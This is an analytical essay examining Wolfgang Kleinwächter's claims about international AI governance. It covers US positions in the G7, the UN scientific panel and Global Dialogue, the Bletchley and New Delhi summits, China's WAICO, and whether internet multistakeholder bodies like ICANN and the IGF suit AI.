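In the Outlook of January 2026, Kleinwächter writes that the United States under Trump sees its G7 partners less as a team for developing a common Western AI policy and "more as a sales market for US tech companies". The AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025 is good evidence for the first part of this claim. The plan, which he summarises in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in July and August 2025* (2025), criticises AI governance efforts at the UN, the G7, the OECD and other bodies, as well as "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'" that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. The passage he quotes does not name the Hiroshima code, but the G7 is one of the bodies criticised and had published a code of conduct with American support less than two years earlier.

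For the second part, he can point to the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios, who told the UN Security Council that Washington wanted to establish "American AI as the global gold standard" and help allies build their own systems with American technology. A tax dispute offers stronger support because Washington used the G7 directly to benefit its companies, although Kleinwächter does not connect the dispute with AI. In the summer of 2025, G7 finance ministers accepted an American request to exempt US companies from parts of the OECD's global tax agreement.

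The evidence from the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Montreal on 9 December 2025 is more mixed. Kleinwächter writes that the ministers' declaration dealt mainly with speeding up AI adoption, especially in small and medium-sized firms, for which they adopted a blueprint and a toolkit. This fits his view, since many of those firms will buy American products. But he omits a passage, quoted by CAIDP, in which the ministers recognised the HAIP reporting framework as a means of building users' trust and noted the interest in its "continued uptake". They also asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. The United States thus joined in supporting a G7 reporting system less than five months after the Action Plan. The Italian institute IAI concludes that Canada's G7 presidency in 2025 achieved "rare digital-policy convergence" and strengthened HAIP.

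G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and endorsed a declaration that their digital ministers had adopted in Paris on 29 May. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter also describes a G7 text on AI openness, signed by the United States, that calls for open-source solutions. The signature suggests that Washington does not reject common G7 texts on principle. Washington may have had a commercial motive, because open American models can win users abroad and create demand for American chips and cloud services.

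Kleinwächter's broader claim, that the United States takes part only when doing so serves its interests, is hard to disprove because almost any agreement it signs can be explained as self-interest. A better test would be whether it accepts a common rule that imposes costs on American companies. The closest example at Evian was the leaders' call on digital service providers to introduce effective age checks for minors, which would affect large American platforms. Like the Hiroshima code, the call is an appeal to companies and carries no penalties.

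## Clubs of states, the United Nations or forums open to all

By the middle of 2026, Kleinwächter counted seven "platforms" for the international debate on AI rules. In his DENIC report for April to June 2026 he lists:

- the OECD's GPAI;
- the G7's HAIP;
- the Bletchley process, a series of AI summits that began in Britain in November 2023;
- the UN, with its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance;
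- initiatives from the global South, particularly India, some Arab countries and the African Union;
- China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), along with Russian activities;
- *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026.

He finds few connections between them and growing uncertainty about who is responsible for what.

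Kleinwächter exaggerates how separate the platforms are. The OECD runs both GPAI and the HAIP reporting framework, and an encyclical is a text rather than a forum. Some people also work on more than one platform. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads the expert group behind the AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and co-chairs the UN panel. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter summarises the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio's group described in February: governments that act before they have evidence may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait may act too late. The UN panel described much the same dilemma in July, which links the two platforms but is also an example of the duplication he complains about.

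### His case for the UN

In his 2026 CircleID essay, Kleinwächter argues that the UN is the natural venue for dealing with AI because AI is a universal problem and the UN, "with all its weaknesses", is the most universal political body. He doesn't want states to decide alone there, since he also applies to AI the Tunis definition, which gives all stakeholders a place.

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, much as the UN's climate panel assesses global warming. Governments and other participants then discuss the report at the Dialogue, but neither body makes rules.

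The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva five days later. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), participants looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards, and a central demand was that humans make the final decision in areas such as policing, health care and military operations. A second Dialogue should follow in New York in May 2027. In autumn 2027 the General Assembly will review the Compact and decide how to proceed with both bodies. Kleinwächter made this review a main topic of his report for July to September 2026, which DENIC published on 21 October.

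Before the Geneva meeting, the first round of online consultations drew 368 requests to speak, and the UN secretariat received more than 1,500 written contributions. Kleinwächter thought the process could become a "success story", but he saw American opposition and the competing platforms as obstacles. The numbers show that many people want to be heard, but not whether anyone acted on their contributions.

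### Like-minded groups and the Bletchley summits

Kleinwächter was writing about groups of like-minded states before the G7 took up generative AI. On 28 April 2022, 60 governments signed a Declaration for the Future of the Internet in Washington. In CircleID's *How to Save the “Past” in the “Future of the Internet”* (2022), he reported that the White House wanted the text to serve as a reference in later negotiations, and traced the idea to the internet's past. A few weeks later he compared the summits of the G7 and BRICS (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in "G7 vs. BRICS", listed on his CircleID author page. The subtitle mentions two summits but "Three Approaches" to governing the internet, which suggests that he did not see the subject simply as a contest between two blocs.

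The Bletchley process is broader than either club. The United States, China, India and the EU supported the declaration at the first summit, which company heads attended alongside political leaders. In his 2024 Outlook on CircleID, Kleinwächter called the event a "London Talkshop" and wondered whether its successors would duplicate the "AI for Good" summits of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes, but at the Paris summit in 2025 the United States refused to sign the final text. In January 2026, Kleinwächter wrote on CircleID that the process's initiatives had stalled.

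His tone changed after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which he called "successful" in his DENIC report for that quarter. The summit attracted 35,000 people from more than 100 countries, although civil society was poorly represented. Ninety-one countries, including the United States, China and Russia, supported the declaration because it avoided specific commitments. He has not explained why this text deserves more credit than the Bletchley Declaration, which he criticised for the same vagueness. The next summits are due in Geneva in 2027 and Abu Dhabi in 2028.

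### The advantages of overlapping bodies

Having many forums can be useful. The OECD can maintain databases and definitions, the G7 can draft a code for developers, and the UN can bring in states that belong to neither. A dispute in one forum does not stop the others. GPAI and the UN, for example, carried on after the American refusal in Paris. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy blog, proposes a similar division of labour for cross-border data, in which the UN can shape global norms and bodies such as the OECD are better placed to put rules into practice.

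Kleinwächter accepts part of this argument. He told the UN in April 2026 that more discussions would bring more ideas and, he hoped, better solutions. But he worries that closed communities will form in which "the right hand" no longer knows what the left is doing. Having many separate discussions is especially hard on small countries, which cannot send experts to every meeting. Participants at the Geneva Dialogue also criticised the fragmentation and called for a "dialogue of dialogues", which would be more useful if it replaced some meetings than if it added another.

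### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to establish "centralized control and global governance of AI". In New Delhi he added that central control in the name of safety increases the danger of tyranny. When the United States voted against appointing the UN panel, it argued that the UN should focus on peace and security instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

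The argument behind this is reasonable. A global regulator could be slow, and it would give governments that censor and spy on their citizens a say over systems developed elsewhere. It might also fix rules before anyone knows which risks are serious, which is one half of the dilemma that Bengio's group described. But the UN panel assesses evidence and does not regulate, so the United States could take part without accepting any rule.

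National sovereignty also offers little protection against dangers that cross borders. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* gives the example of a pandemic caused by a bioweapon that someone abroad has made with AI's help. The US government has become more cautious at home, as two presidential directives from June 2026 show (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). On 20 July, 1,384 employees of AI companies went further and asked it to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. As Kleinwächter quotes their statement, they do not name the UN as the place for this effort.

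The United States objects to universal governance and prefers international groups whose members it can choose. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative with selected partners to secure the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Kleinwächter writes that the initiative had 25 member states by the summer of 2026.

### WAICO and the case for leaving decisions to states

Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, Kenya, Russia, Serbia and South Africa, signed the treaty founding WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By Kleinwächter's count, it had 38 members at the end of August, none of them Western. He reports that the nine-page treaty has no role for non-state representatives. In his previous quarterly report, written when the statutes were still unclear, he had described the planned organisation as "non-governmental". He cites Wikipedia's article on WAICO for the founding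 rather than the treaty, so his reading of the text calls for some caution.

China and its partners can defend an organisation of states on democratic as well as practical grounds. Governments can turn an agreement into law, and many answer to voters, while technology companies answer to their owners. A poor country has a foreign ministry but may have no large AI company and few campaign groups that can afford to travel to Geneva, so an open forum can become one more place where Western companies speak. The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission supports this suspicion. The commission aims to promote multistakeholder governance, and its members include executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, but Kleinwächter notes that none represent civil society.

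Kleinwächter shares some of Beijing's positions. By his account, a Chinese white paper of June 2026 supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance, opposes technology monopolies and promotes open-source development. He also wants the UN to lead and counts open source among the principles of AI governance. They differ over who should take part, which matters most where the government itself is a threat to people. Kleinwächter writes that many authoritarian African states are particularly interested in Chinese surveillance software. An organisation that admits only governments excludes the people those states would monitor with it.

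Joining WAICO does not by itself show that a government wants to exclude everyone else. Brazil and Serbia also belong to GPAI, which gives companies and civil society at least an advisory role, and Brazil hosted the 2014 conference on multistakeholder principles for the internet. A government could join simply because WAICO promises to help the global South build independent AI infrastructure.

### Wide membership or the states with the leading developers

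Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so someone who worries chiefly about their most powerful systems could reasonably put an agreement between these two states ahead of one among all 193 UN members. In the 2024 Outlook, Kleinwächter cites the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who wanted the two countries to negotiate over military AI as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold consultations on AI, but Kleinwächter was unsure how far these would cover military uses. Existing clubs are no substitute for such talks, since China is not in the G7 and the United States is not in WAICO.

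Broad forums have also brought the United States and China together, but the resulting texts were vague. The clearest comparison comes from the New Delhi summit, where 91 countries endorsed seven very general principles, while a more concrete framework for sharing trustworthy AI tools had only 19 signatories. These included Canada, Egypt and France, but not the United States or China. The smaller group could agree on more, but it lacked the countries with most of the leading developers.

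Wide membership also brings in people who can raise problems that developers in California or Hangzhou may overlook. The UN panel has seven African members out of 40, whereas Senegal is the only African country in GPAI. The panel's members are experts rather than delegates, but their presence still gives African governments more reason to trust its findings. Kleinwächter's argument from universality is strong for assessing AI's effects and deciding who should benefit from it. It is weaker for safety limits on the most capable models, because only a few governments may have the power to solve a problem that affects every country.

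### Do the G7 countries avoid taking a position on the UN?

Kleinwächter writes in the DENIC report for April to June 2026 that the G7 countries "have so far avoided taking a stance on the UN process". He has some evidence for this if he means the G7 as a group. In the January Outlook, he notes that the UN's AI initiatives were not on the agenda when G7 digital ministers met in Montreal in December 2025. He also mentions no UN body on AI in his DENIC account of the Evian summit and the Paris ministerial declaration, both from mid-2026.

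The claim is wrong about the individual countries. The United States took a clear position by voting against the panel. Kleinwächter writes in the Outlook that the EU countries view the panel and the Dialogue positively, and three of them, France, Germany and Italy, belong to the G7. He gives the vote as 146 to two, with two abstentions, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. By his count, no other G7 country opposed the panel, but some states did not vote, so the total does not show that all six supported it.

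He is careless with the details of this vote. In two texts he dates it to 3 February 2026, but it took place on 12 February. In his April to June report he writes that Ukraine voted against because the panel includes a Russian, but in his previous quarterly report he writes that Ukraine abstained. The Ukrainian statement he links to in the later report confirms the abstention.

The G7's silence probably reflects American opposition more than a shared reluctance. G7 members must all agree on a declaration, so one government can block a mention of the UN that the others would accept. This would also explain how European governments can support the UN panel in New York and leave it out of a G7 declaration a few months later.

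### Can the UN succeed against American opposition?

Kleinwächter's own account of UN history gives grounds for doubt. In the 2026 CircleID essay, he recalls a 1948 conference on freedom of information that failed as the Cold War began. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries sought a "New World Information and Communication Order", but the effort collapsed in a dispute over state control of the media, and the United States left UNESCO. The World Summit on the Information Society succeeded in 2003 and 2005, when many governments believed that globalisation could benefit everyone. In his examples, the UN reached agreement when the major powers wanted one.

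The twenty-year review of that summit is a more encouraging precedent. Kleinwächter reported in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in October 2025* (2025) that, during the negotiations, Russia rejected all references to the Global Digital Compact and the United States objected to those to the UN's development goals. The General Assembly still adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*. But the United States disputed parts of that text, whereas it rejects the AI process as a whole.

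The UN bodies have completed their first tasks without American consent. The panel delivered its report in time for the Dialogue, and two of its members work at American universities. Microsoft, Google and Meta have expressed interest in the process. Their interest could matter more than a diplomat's presence, because companies hold much of the information the panel needs about advanced models. But the UN has no power to make them share it.

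A panel that gathers evidence can therefore work despite American opposition, but a UN rule for American developers would have little force unless Washington or a large market such as the EU enforced it. The United States may also try to restrict the UN's supporting work. A summary on CircleID describes an American proposal to prohibit the ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, and to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the agency's AI resolution. The ITU has been among the strongest supporters of the UN process, so such a ban would affect that process as well as the agency.

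### How much of the internet's model fits AI

In January 2024 Kleinwächter asked whether "something like an ICANN" would make sense for AI. Others were looking to organisations of states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had mentioned the UN's climate panel. Kleinwächter suggested taking inspiration from multistakeholder bodies instead, but he did not say what an ICANN for AI would manage in place of internet names and addresses.

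ICANN's record is also in dispute. One critic on CircleID reviews more than a dozen cases from its independent review process, in which parties challenge its decisions. The critic finds structural failures and warns against using ICANN as a blueprint for AI. Another CircleID contributor argues that "multistakeholder" does not describe a governance model, and that the internet institutions were unique because they broke with state sovereignty. If so, they are an unlikely model for AI, which the United States and China treat as a source of national power.

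By April 2026 Kleinwächter was making a much more modest proposal, that the UN's AI panel exchange liaisons with the Multistakeholder Advisory Group of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which prepares the forum's meetings. The European forum EuroDIG took up a version with non-voting liaisons in Brussels on 26 May. The IGF's advisory group postponed discussing the idea at its June meeting in Nairobi. Kleinwächter found no internet specialists on the AI panel apart from its co-chair Maria Ressa, who also helped to lead the IGF's Leadership Panel, so the proposal addresses a real gap and would require almost no resources.

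However, liaisons would not give more power to either the IGF or the panel, which can only advise. Joanna Kulesza, a law professor whom Kleinwächter quotes in the January Outlook, argues in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) that the IGF's "permanence has not translated into authority". The General Assembly had made the forum permanent a few weeks earlier. She writes that governments now make many of the important rules through security policy, criminal law and alliances, and that the IGF's influence is largely indirect.

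Kulesza's criticism is especially relevant to AI because Kleinwächter concedes that AI needs more regulation than the internet did, and a forum without authority can do less on its own about a technology that needs enforceable rules. Kleinwächter can point to reforms. Experts who met in New York in April proposed that the IGF produce more usable results, and one of its four new policy networks will deal with AI. The experts also wanted to keep the IGF from becoming a negotiating body, which protects open discussion but means that decisions are made elsewhere.

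Kulesza sees more room for influence after governments have agreed on a rule, when someone has to work out how to apply it. For AI, engineers and civil society could help define what a safety test must measure or which incidents a company must report, while governments would still adopt and enforce the law. This is less than the "shared decision making" that Kleinwächter calls for at the end of the January Outlook, but it would give outsiders a say over details that a law's effect often depends on.
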